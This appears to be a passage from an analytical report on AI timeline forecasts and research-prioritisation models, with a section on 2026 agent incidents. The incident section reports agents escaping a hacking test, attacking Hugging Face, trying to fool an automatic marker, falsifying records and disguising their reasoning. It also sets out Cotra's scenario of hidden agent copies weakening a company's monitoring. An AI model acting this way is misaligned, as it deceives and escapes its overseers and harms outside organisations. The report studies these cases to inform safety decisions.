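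- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August forecasts were only slightly earlier. The change on 10 November was much bigger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive during 2027, and gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

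Others expect a longer wait. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Ord gives an 80 per cent interval of 3 to 100 years for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, as an example of long timelines. Erdil's forecast is for the full automation of remote work.

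| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| thezvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
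| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | 50% by 2038 |
| Erdil | Quoted by Ord in March 2026 | All remote work | 50% by 2045 |

Even the long forecasts have become much shorter. Ord reproduces a chart showing that the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period.

Some forecasts in the table are compatible because they are about different events. AI could take over the work of AI researchers years before it does every remote job. Ord notes that people might reserve the last 1 per cent of remote jobs for humans, for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships.

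### Where the dates come from

The AI Futures Project's preferred method in August was to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolate. Kokotajlo thought that programmers at AI companies were working twice as fast with AI. He assumed that the gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

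The same calculation with other inputs that Kokotajlo considered gives very different dates.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |

The 4 comes from an April survey of Anthropic's staff, who may well have overestimated. The 1.04 is the low end of the range in a METR study. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today therefore moves the forecast by more than two and a half years.

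The group also extrapolated from company revenue and from METR's time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence. The agreement is fairly weak evidence, since the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group admits it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

### The November evidence

The main reason for the change in November was METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which would make the speed-up from AI alone about 1.7-fold (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Three months earlier, the chance of this by November had been below 4 per cent even under Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one.

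Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from the new figure in several ways. Using employees' estimates of their own productivity, they got mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, and using Anthropic's record of which tasks it had automated, they got late 2027. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November, the median date was February 2027. The dates were later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

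Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why doubling the pace of AI progress would take more than a doubling in the pace at which methods improve. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full report.

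Better methods in turn need both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers have to work about nine times as fast for methods to improve three times as fast. Cotra put the required speed-up at four to nine times, then raised her estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about twelve times, according to The Indian Express. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration leads to further acceleration, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

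Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. The redacted material includes their reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the continuing acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would have given competitors a guide to going faster.

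Evidence from other companies points to slower progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, although many of its employees use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI resources a day. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looks at work that people inside OpenAI and Google give to AI. It finds that between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart suggest.

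Naam used little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released figures of the same quality. Anthropic may be ahead, or METR's benchmark scores may overstate what Anthropic's models can do in messy work. OpenAI's evidence is easier to check, but METR had much deeper access to the company it studied. A planner should probably treat a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 as a serious possibility and keep a good deal of probability on the 2030s.

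### A capability date is not a decision date

The foundation needs to know how long it has left to choose, and none of these forecasters predicts that. thezvi distinguishes several events that people mean when they discuss timelines, including the arrival of a capability, its effects in the physical world, the moment when humans drop out of AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

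If a company trains an AI system that does research, gives it the wrong goals and lets it design its successors, a better training method that appears a month later may be useless. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align such a system. Research on how to align it has to finish before the system exists, with enough time left for engineers to adopt the method.

Other decisions come much later, which is why Greenblatt assigned 40 per cent of the importance of all decisions to those made after 2036. Elections and grant rounds run on their own schedules whatever happens in AI.

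Forecasts also depend on decisions that could slow AI development. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a planner accepts a 50 per cent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 on that assumption, and sees a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. Her forecast should be 35 per cent. If she used the 50 per cent figure unadjusted, she would think she had less time than she probably does.

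### What a five-year project keeps

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord responds to the disagreement by planning for the whole range of dates. Well-informed people from different fields disagree, so anyone with a narrow forecast must be nearly certain that most of them are wrong. Individual forecasts are also wide. In the spring, Kokotajlo gave a 28 per cent chance of transformative AI in the current presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that, and 24 per cent later still. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

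A book needs about five years to have much effect, counting the contract, the writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more for people to read it and respond. Ord used to think he had no time to write another one, but he sees only a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. A book therefore keeps 80 per cent of the value it would have with no deadline.

One commenter on Ord's essay gave AI research about a 25 per cent chance of being fully automated within two and a half years and a 50 per cent chance within five. This event is narrower than Ord's and could happen some time before the civilisational changes he describes. The next table shows the chance that a project produces its benefits before each forecaster's event, based on their spring forecasts.

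| Forecaster | Event | Project of about 3 years | Project of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Transformative AI | 90% | 80% |
| Kokotajlo | AI that matches top experts | 72% | Between 37% and 50% |
| The commenter | Full automation of AI research | About 75% | 50% |

A five-year project that keeps 80 per cent of its value is better than a quick alternative if it would otherwise be worth more than 1.25 times as much. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

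Slow projects are worth much less under the November forecasts. If top-expert-dominating AI has a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, even a one-year project starting now keeps only 35 to 65 per cent of its value, unless it is still useful afterwards.

Ord's distribution also differs in shape from the constant-rate model used earlier. With a median of twelve years, that model gives a 25 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, while Ord gives 20 per cent. The model gives only a 0.3 per cent chance that transformative AI takes more than a century to arrive, whereas Ord gives 10 per cent. Very slow projects, such as founding a research field, therefore look better under Ord's distribution than under the constant-rate model.

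Ord supports this with examples from his own career. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When he started his book *The Precipice*, he worried that AGI might be too close, but people working on the biggest risks tell him it inspired them to do that work. These examples show how large the rewards of slow projects can be, but they are weak evidence about the average, because Ord chose successes and most of that work took place when expected timelines were much longer.

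The value of a slow project depends on more than whether it finishes in time. Ord expects different leaders by 2035, perhaps different leading AI companies, and possibly unemployment above 10 per cent because of AI. A plan written around the people now in office would be worth little in that world. So the answers from some slow projects lose value with time, but not those from projects that train people or develop basic ideas. Ord also thinks direct work is more valuable today because few people now work on AI safety and governance. He thinks this increase is sometimes larger than the value a slow project loses because it might finish too late.

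Recent forecasts support his wide range better than any single date. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. In November it calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of that scenario. The group forecasts AI full-time, yet its view changed that much in three months, largely because of one report.

### Which dates to plan for

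The same work may achieve more on some timelines than on others, so probability isn't the only reason to focus on a date. In their Forethought note on leverage, MacAskill and Mia Taylor distinguish two kinds of work.

- Work against AI takeover is worth the reduction in the risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.
- Work on the quality of the future, such as preventing a coup, is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

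MacAskill and Taylor each estimated how good a future without a takeover would be if companies fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. On their scale, 1 means a near-best future is certain.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both authors rated 2035 highest. If AI advances very suddenly in 2027, a small group has a better chance of seizing power. By 2045 China is more likely to lead, and both think extreme concentration of power is much more likely if China leads.

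Taylor's value for 2035 is 29 per cent higher than her value for 2027, and MacAskill's is 54 per cent higher. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if the date were 2035. If both dates are equally likely, she should concentrate on 2027 only if she could cut the risk in that case by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the threshold rises to about 2.6 to 3.1 points.

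MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would meet the condition for equally likely dates. Funders probably wouldn't, because there are too few projects and trained people to use tens of billions of dollars quickly. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, and at those rates its resources would be two to six times as large in eight years.

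They conclude that work to prevent AI takeover probably achieves most on timelines of two to ten years, with direct work most effective toward the short end of that range and funding toward the long end. Work to improve the quality of the future achieves most on timelines of ten years or more. Takeover is less likely on those timelines, because more people will have worked on preventing it and AI will probably advance more slowly at the critical moment. Improvements to the future are therefore more likely to matter.

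The numbers are guesses. MacAskill and Taylor differ by a factor of almost five on 2027, and they say they could easily have ranked the shortest timeline first if they had made the estimates on another day. Their method of multiplying is more useful than the numbers, since people who argue for focusing on 2027 often count only the risk they could remove.

The commenter on Ord's essay argued the opposite. He agreed with tlevin that work aimed at early dates is neglected and easier to target, and added that the danger is greater if AI arrives early. He found that work aimed at short timelines usually transfers well to longer ones, and that work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to shorter ones.

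Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds a reason to focus on early arrival that applies to people who think catastrophe unlikely overall. Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving early, with a 50 per cent risk of disaster, and an 80 per cent chance of arriving late, with a 5 per cent risk. The early case contributes 10 percentage points of the total risk and the late case 4. Someone who cares mainly about preventing disaster should therefore spend most of her effort on the early case, even though it is less likely.

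Delaney also thinks it is easier to switch from a short plan to a long one than from a long plan to a short one, because if transformative AI arrives late there is time to make a new plan. Community building is an exception, since nobody can rush it at the end. He suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's own forecast. For Ord, who gives a 20 per cent chance of arrival within five years and 50 per cent within twelve, that would be about 2033, which leaves time to finish a five-year project begun now.

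Delaney's rule is a reasonable starting point for one person, but he would want people in a community to specialise. Staff at AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on long ones, even if both groups agree about the probabilities.

### Buying time for answers

Another commenter on Ord's essay had seen almost no research on how to solve AI problems other than alignment if time is short. The best answer the commenter knew was to pause AI. A slowdown would raise p for every study. The next table shows the chance that a study finishes in time, using the earlier model with a three-year median wait for the decision point.

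| Length of study | No slowdown | One-year pause | Two-year pause | AI advances at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 79% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 years | 50% | 63% | 79% | 71% |
| 5 years | 31% | 40% | 50% | 56% |

A pause helps most with studies short enough to finish during it. Permanently halving the speed of AI progress helps the five-year study more than a two-year pause does. The table assumes that a slowdown delays the decision point by the same amount, which is doubtful for laws. Legislators might even vote sooner during a pause, because people would be paying attention.

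Support for slowing down has grown this year. On 12 September Amodei, who opposes a complete halt, called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, describes Kokotajlo's "Plan A", in which global rules would postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and open AI training and data centres to scientists and inspectors.

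In 2026, Bostrom asked when humanity should build superintelligence if only the interests of people already alive count. He compared building it to surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejected the comparison with Russian roulette. The drawback of waiting is that people whom superintelligence might have saved die in the meantime.

On that view, a delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe enough to outweigh the deaths that occur in the meantime. Suppose superintelligence either kills everyone or ends death from disease and ageing. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent, a one-year delay must lower it by more than about 0.4 percentage points, and a ten-year delay, as in Kokotajlo's plan, by about 4. If the risk is only 10 per cent, the figures are about 0.7 points for one year and 7 for ten.

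Critics objected to the premise. One argued that people alive today care about the future of humanity, and that governments plan for climate change and nuclear waste over periods much longer than a lifetime. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on the current population than on people who don't exist yet, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it. Anyone who counts future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. So the case for a slowdown depends less on this dispute than on whether the extra time would reduce the risk at all.

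More time before superintelligence would not automatically help. MacAskill and Taylor note that the years before it arrives may be unusually dangerous, because AI could help people make biological weapons before it helps anyone defend against them, and great powers could go to war over who builds superintelligence first. A delay spent waiting would add to those risks without any benefit.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He would probably slow down now, until companies and governments have the security, institutions and risk management to stop later, when stopping matters most.

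Christiano thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes produces models that cheat more cleverly, and nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. Researchers would therefore have to use any extra time to develop a training method that works and a way to verify it that a deceptive model couldn't fool. Nobody knows how long that would take, so it is hard to say whether a pause of one or two years would be enough.

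Security is more predictable, because it depends more on money, engineers and new equipment than on discoveries. Lifland and colleagues fear that if a company builds a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself. A pause that ended before companies could prevent such theft might slow only the companies that observed it.

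A slowdown also needs an agreed measure of speed, so that companies can tell whether others are complying. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as measured in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. OpenAI has published its own record and asked competitors to do the same. The measure is probably easy to report, but it would miss improvements from later training and, like limits on training computation, those from giving a model more computing power while it answers.

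## What unfolding events teach without a study

A slowdown would also leave more time to learn from events about questions that nobody has studied. Free information is evidence that arrives without anyone commissioning research. If the campaign's bill fails in committee next spring, the foundation will learn something about legislators whether or not it has paid for research. The more free information there is, the higher r, the chance that the answer would have come anyway.

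### What a study adds

A study makes a difference only if it finishes before the decision point and events still haven't settled the question when that point comes. Suppose the decision point arrives at a constant yearly rate d, events settle the question at a constant rate f, and the study takes s years. The chance that the study makes the difference is then

d / (d + f) × e^(−(d + f)s)

The exponential is the chance that neither the decision nor the free answer has come by the time the study ends, and the fraction is the chance that the decision then comes first. The next table multiplies their product by 32, the value of a perfect answer to the foundation, and assumes a median wait of three years for the decision point.

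| Length of study | Events never settle it | Events settle it, ten-year median | Three-year median | One-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 | 23 | 14 | 6 |
| 1 year | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 years | 16 | 10 | 4 | 0.5 |

When events can answer a question without a study, slow studies lose the most value. If events usually give the answer within a year, a three-month study keeps about a fifth of its value and a three-year study keeps almost none.

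Most events give only part of an answer. Suppose a committee vote will point to the right world four times in five. Before the vote, the foundation can expect a perfect study done afterwards to be worth 18.4 instead of 32, because the vote itself is worth 13.6. If the vote points to world X, the foundation becomes 86 per cent sure of X and the study is worth only 11. If it points to Y, the study is worth 27. An unclear result that left the foundation about 44 per cent sure of X would raise the study's value to 44, so an event can also make research more worthwhile.

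### Learning from time and learning from use

Two economic models of AI differ on where information comes from without a study, and so they lead to different advice. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), each of an economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses (a "disaster" in the model). If it does, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back, and the damage is larger the more powerful the technology has become.

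Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it look less likely. People learn this at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology, so waiting exposes them to less harm without slowing their learning. The best plan is therefore to adopt slowly at first and speed up later.

In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. A sector that adopts the new technology has even odds of being unable to go back to the old one. If the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, with only about 3 per cent of sectors switching in the first 20. If it raises growth to 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for more caution because it increases the possible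 damage, and because a short delay matters less when the later gains are large.

In this example, waiting provides evidence slowly. Three years without a disaster reduce its probability only from 20 to about 18 per cent, and ten years reduce it to 13 per cent. If the average wait for a disaster were two years instead of 20, three quiet years would reduce the probability to about 5 per cent. The average wait is a guess, and the recommended pace depends heavily on it.

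Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed the assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his two-period model, people discover harm only when AI is used, and the chance of noticing it in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

Suppose there are two periods, and the second counts 90 per cent as much as the first. Each unit of use brings a benefit of 1, and a loss of 4 if AI is harmful. If society cannot learn from use, it should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. If it can learn from use and undo its choice, it should adopt fully at any chance of harm up to about 39 per cent, because finding out is worth the risk of one bad period.

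When adoption is irreversible, the share of the economy that should adopt in the first period depends on how worried people already are, as the next table shows. The last column uses Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that learning needs only time, with an even chance of detecting the harm before the second period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning only from use | Learning only from time |
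|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 27% | 0% | 45% | 0% |

(The 2024 draft misprints two of its formulas, but the expected values from which it derives them give these figures.)

If people learn about AI simply as time passes, early adopters take a risk without adding any knowledge, so everyone should wait. If people learn only by using AI, an optimist should keep part of the economy from adopting it in case the news is bad, and a mild pessimist should try it on a moderate scale to find out. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may help people learn, though it may also increase the risk. Gans prefers small experiments to a pause, as he argued in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024). Such experiments would cost money and need someone to design them, so they are studies carried out in the world.

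A regulator may not know which model is closer to the truth. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) covers the case where both kinds of learning happen at once, and the company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows, by limiting how far the company may expand the technology in each period and adjusting that limit as evidence comes in. This is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to keep later.

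However, the regulator can adjust the limit only based on what they know. If they hear about an accident four months late, the limit will not have reflected it for those four months.

### The incidents of 2026

People learned a lot about AI agents this year without having to run a study. In July, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google also got into outside organisations' systems during tests run by the Israeli security company Irregular. In Australia, an OpenAI agent reportedly opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the national health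 insurance scheme.

These lessons don't fit either economic model neatly. Learning them didn't require adopting AI across the economy, since the Hugging Face attack and the Irregular cases came from tests. But somebody had to run capable agents, so waiting alone wouldn't have been enough. A country that delayed adoption while companies kept testing would still have learned them, and so would its neighbours. If the companies had stopped testing too, nobody would have learned them.

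### How free the lessons were

The known damage was small for an attack involving 700 agents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the intruders had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and reported no effect on other customers' material. This information came out slowly, though.

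| What happened | When | Who learned of it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Peaked 11–13 July | The public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible, 21 July | 8 days |
| The same attack | Peaked 11–13 July | The public got an independent account of the agents' behaviour, 26 August | 44 days |
| Access to Medicare files | 18 June | The Australian government, 10 September | 84 days |
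| Google model's intrusion | May | The public, when Google confirmed it in September | About 4 months |

OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done until a week after the attack. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether its own data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had attacked a less watchful company, OpenAI might have found out much later.

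In late July, Irregular told all four companies about the problem in its tests. The companies disclosed it up to seven weeks apart, and Google was last (Constantin 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, has compiled 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents did harm their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. A 70-day delay matters little to the foundation, which has only about a 4 per cent chance of passing its decision point in that time. But if a company's decision on whether to start its next training run has a median wait of three months, there is a 41 per cent chance that the news comes too late. The delay is also longer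 than the 60-day minimum for the waiting period Amodei proposed.

The median is probably too low, because it leaves out incidents that never became public. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents in tests, and that it made 27 of them public. OpenAI disputes the suit, and no court has tested the claims. If the figures are right, about two-thirds of those incidents had no disclosure date. Many of the undisclosed ones may have been trivial, since losing control of an agent doesn't mean it attacked anyone.

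### One answer that events supplied

The incidents showed that AI agents will break into real organisations without anyone asking them to. Nobody designed the Hugging Face attack, and its victim was a real company, so sceptics can no longer say, as they could before July, that such behaviour happens only in experiments designed to provoke it. One confirmed case is enough to show that agents sometimes do this, so a new study asking whether they ever do would now be worth almost nothing. For that question r turned out to be close to 1, though nobody could have known this at the start of the year.

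Events answered it quickly because the answer needed no interpretation. Most of the other questions that the incidents raised do need it.

### What agents wanted

The first accounts of the attack were wrong in important respects. They suggested that one or two agents had carried it out, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) corrected this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

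Cotra had followed the news closely, but in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) she lists five things she had misunderstood. She had expected that a few agents had escaped separately. She had thought reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other might be garbled, but the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Some agents volunteered to fail their own tasks so that the group could learn something. Others tried to falsify the record of what they had done.

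Her biggest correction concerned the agents' motive. They had already found a way to produce the answers to their test without solving the problems as intended, but they feared that the automatic marker would notice. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the marker worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers, as she and many others had assumed.

Hugging Face's investigators had reached a different conclusion. They reconstructed about 17,600 actions on and around their own systems and inferred that the attackers were after solutions to the test. The METR and Redwood investigators had better evidence on this point because they could read the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. But the transcripts weren't wholly reliable, since about 7 per cent contained entries in which an agent had disguised what it was doing, mostly in small trials.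 OpenAI also hasn't published the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't easily judge how far the wording encouraged them.

According to OpenAI's report, some of the tasks may have been impossible, and the agents behaved worst when they had a hard task and plenty of time. The hardest 22 per cent of tasks accounted for 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. Researchers could test whether these conditions cause the bad behaviour by giving agents impossible tasks in a properly sealed environment and varying the time allowed.

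People therefore drew a false conclusion about motive from the event alone, and it took an investigation to correct it. The investigation was quick partly because the event left so much evidence and partly because OpenAI let outsiders see it. A company that keeps good records in advance learns much more from each accident. After the attack, METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

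### How common such behaviour is

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Manifold counts 59, and California alleges more than 80 at OpenAI alone. These totals use different definitions, so they can't be compared, and none includes the number of times agents ran without trouble. Ten thousand incidents would be a rate of one in 100,000 if companies ran agents a billion times, but one in 100 if they ran them a million times.

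Events are a poor guide to how often accidents happen, because people report accidents but seldom report uneventful days. The AI Security Institute did report a total, ten bad runs out of 122, but its tests were too unusual to show how agents behave in ordinary use.

The public record also makes it hard to tell whether newer models are worse. Only 12 per cent of the incidents in Manifold's list, about seven cases, were reported with the exact model and version, and 24 per cent with a full explanation of the cause. Four of the best-known disclosures share part of their cause. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, blames a mistake by his company, which had not set up the intended barriers between the models and the internet. Treating the four companies' cases as separate containment failures would count that mistake four times.

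Lahav's explanation covers how the models got out, but not why they went on to break into other people's systems. The four cases are closer to independent evidence on that question, because different companies trained the models. His explanation also doesn't apply to the Hugging Face attack, which started in OpenAI's own test environment.

### What the incidents imply for stronger systems

Cotra thinks the attack went far beyond earlier cheating, in which single agents edited a test or looked up an answer. She argues that one more jump of that size in scale, cooperation and deceit could lead agents to set up copies of themselves inside an AI company, hidden from its staff. Those copies might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled how it developed AI. She expects the most advanced agents to be capable of setting up such hidden copies by about the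 end of February 2027.

Lahav, by contrast, puts the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade very close to zero. He has a commercial interest in treating the breaches as a setup error that his company fixed the same day, while Cotra works for an organisation whose job is to look for such dangers. Several readers of Cotra's post also had doubts. One could not see how agents would seize power within six months, and another replied that only the first step, the hidden copies, was due by then. A third suggested the agents may simply have been trying very hard to finish their task. Another asked why OpenAI hadn't disconnected the machines from the internet.

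If the cause was mainly impossible tasks combined with weak barriers, companies could prevent most repeats by fixing both, even with much stronger models. If training is making agents more willing to deceive their developers and cooperate against them, better barriers will only postpone the problem. Events in 2027 may help show which explanation is right, but a foundation or government that has to choose before then would learn more from the sealed experiment with impossible tasks.

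### When events can't teach

Outsiders learn from events only what somebody discloses. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has agreed to let METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations examine its internal systems, but Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. This access will probably make outsiders more likely to understand the next incident, though OpenAI will still control part of the evidence.

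Information from unfolding events also comes with the harm it reveals. An AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down hospitals could show the foundation that legislators are willing to act, but patients would already have been harmed. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, only a disaster can settle whether the technology is capable of causing one.

A catastrophe that can happen only once, such as a permanent AI takeover, would come too late to inform any decision. People would have to learn from smaller accidents and from years without incident, which are less reassuring when the danger can hide. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a company's agents are secretly working against it. If such agents would cause a visible incident within a year 90 per cent of the time, a year without one would lower the probability to about 2 per cent. If they were careful enough to cause one only 20 per cent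 of the time, the probability would still be about 17 per cent.

Cotra fears that things are heading this way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool an automatic marker and made little effort to hide from people, which is largely why investigators could reconstruct what they did. She cautioned that this clear warning "might be the last one we get." If she is right, r for questions about deceptive AI will fall as the systems become more capable, and what events taught without a study in 2026 will be a poor guide to how much they will teach later.

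## Whether AI systems can take over the postponed research

AI systems might later answer some of the questions that events leave open. People who favour punting count on this, and it raises r the way free information does. But it makes today's study redundant only if the systems can complete this type of work before the decision point, and if the decision-makers have access to the systems and good reason to trust the results.

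Most of the evidence from 2026 is about AI research, which AI companies have the strongest reasons to automate and the best records of.

### What the companies report

In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI did its own measurement, using an AI classifier to review its researchers' sessions with coding agents, judge which tasks had succeeded, and sort the tasks by how long a person would have needed.

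Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line reminder or a correction that rescued the project, and OpenAI doesn't say which was more common. It also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which would be common in strategy research.

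OpenAI also sorted what its agents wrote by research task, using a list from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the total. That could mean agents plan badly, or only that planning takes few words and researchers like to do it themselves.

Anthropic published its own measure eleven days later in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in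 February, but did none of it fully autonomously.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 types. Claude then studied how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

Anthropic used to rely more on asking its staff. In May, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people answer such surveys unreliably. Work records are a better source than opinions, but Anthropic's own model, Claude, still rates the tasks. Outside researchers could check its ratings by rating a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing Claude's.

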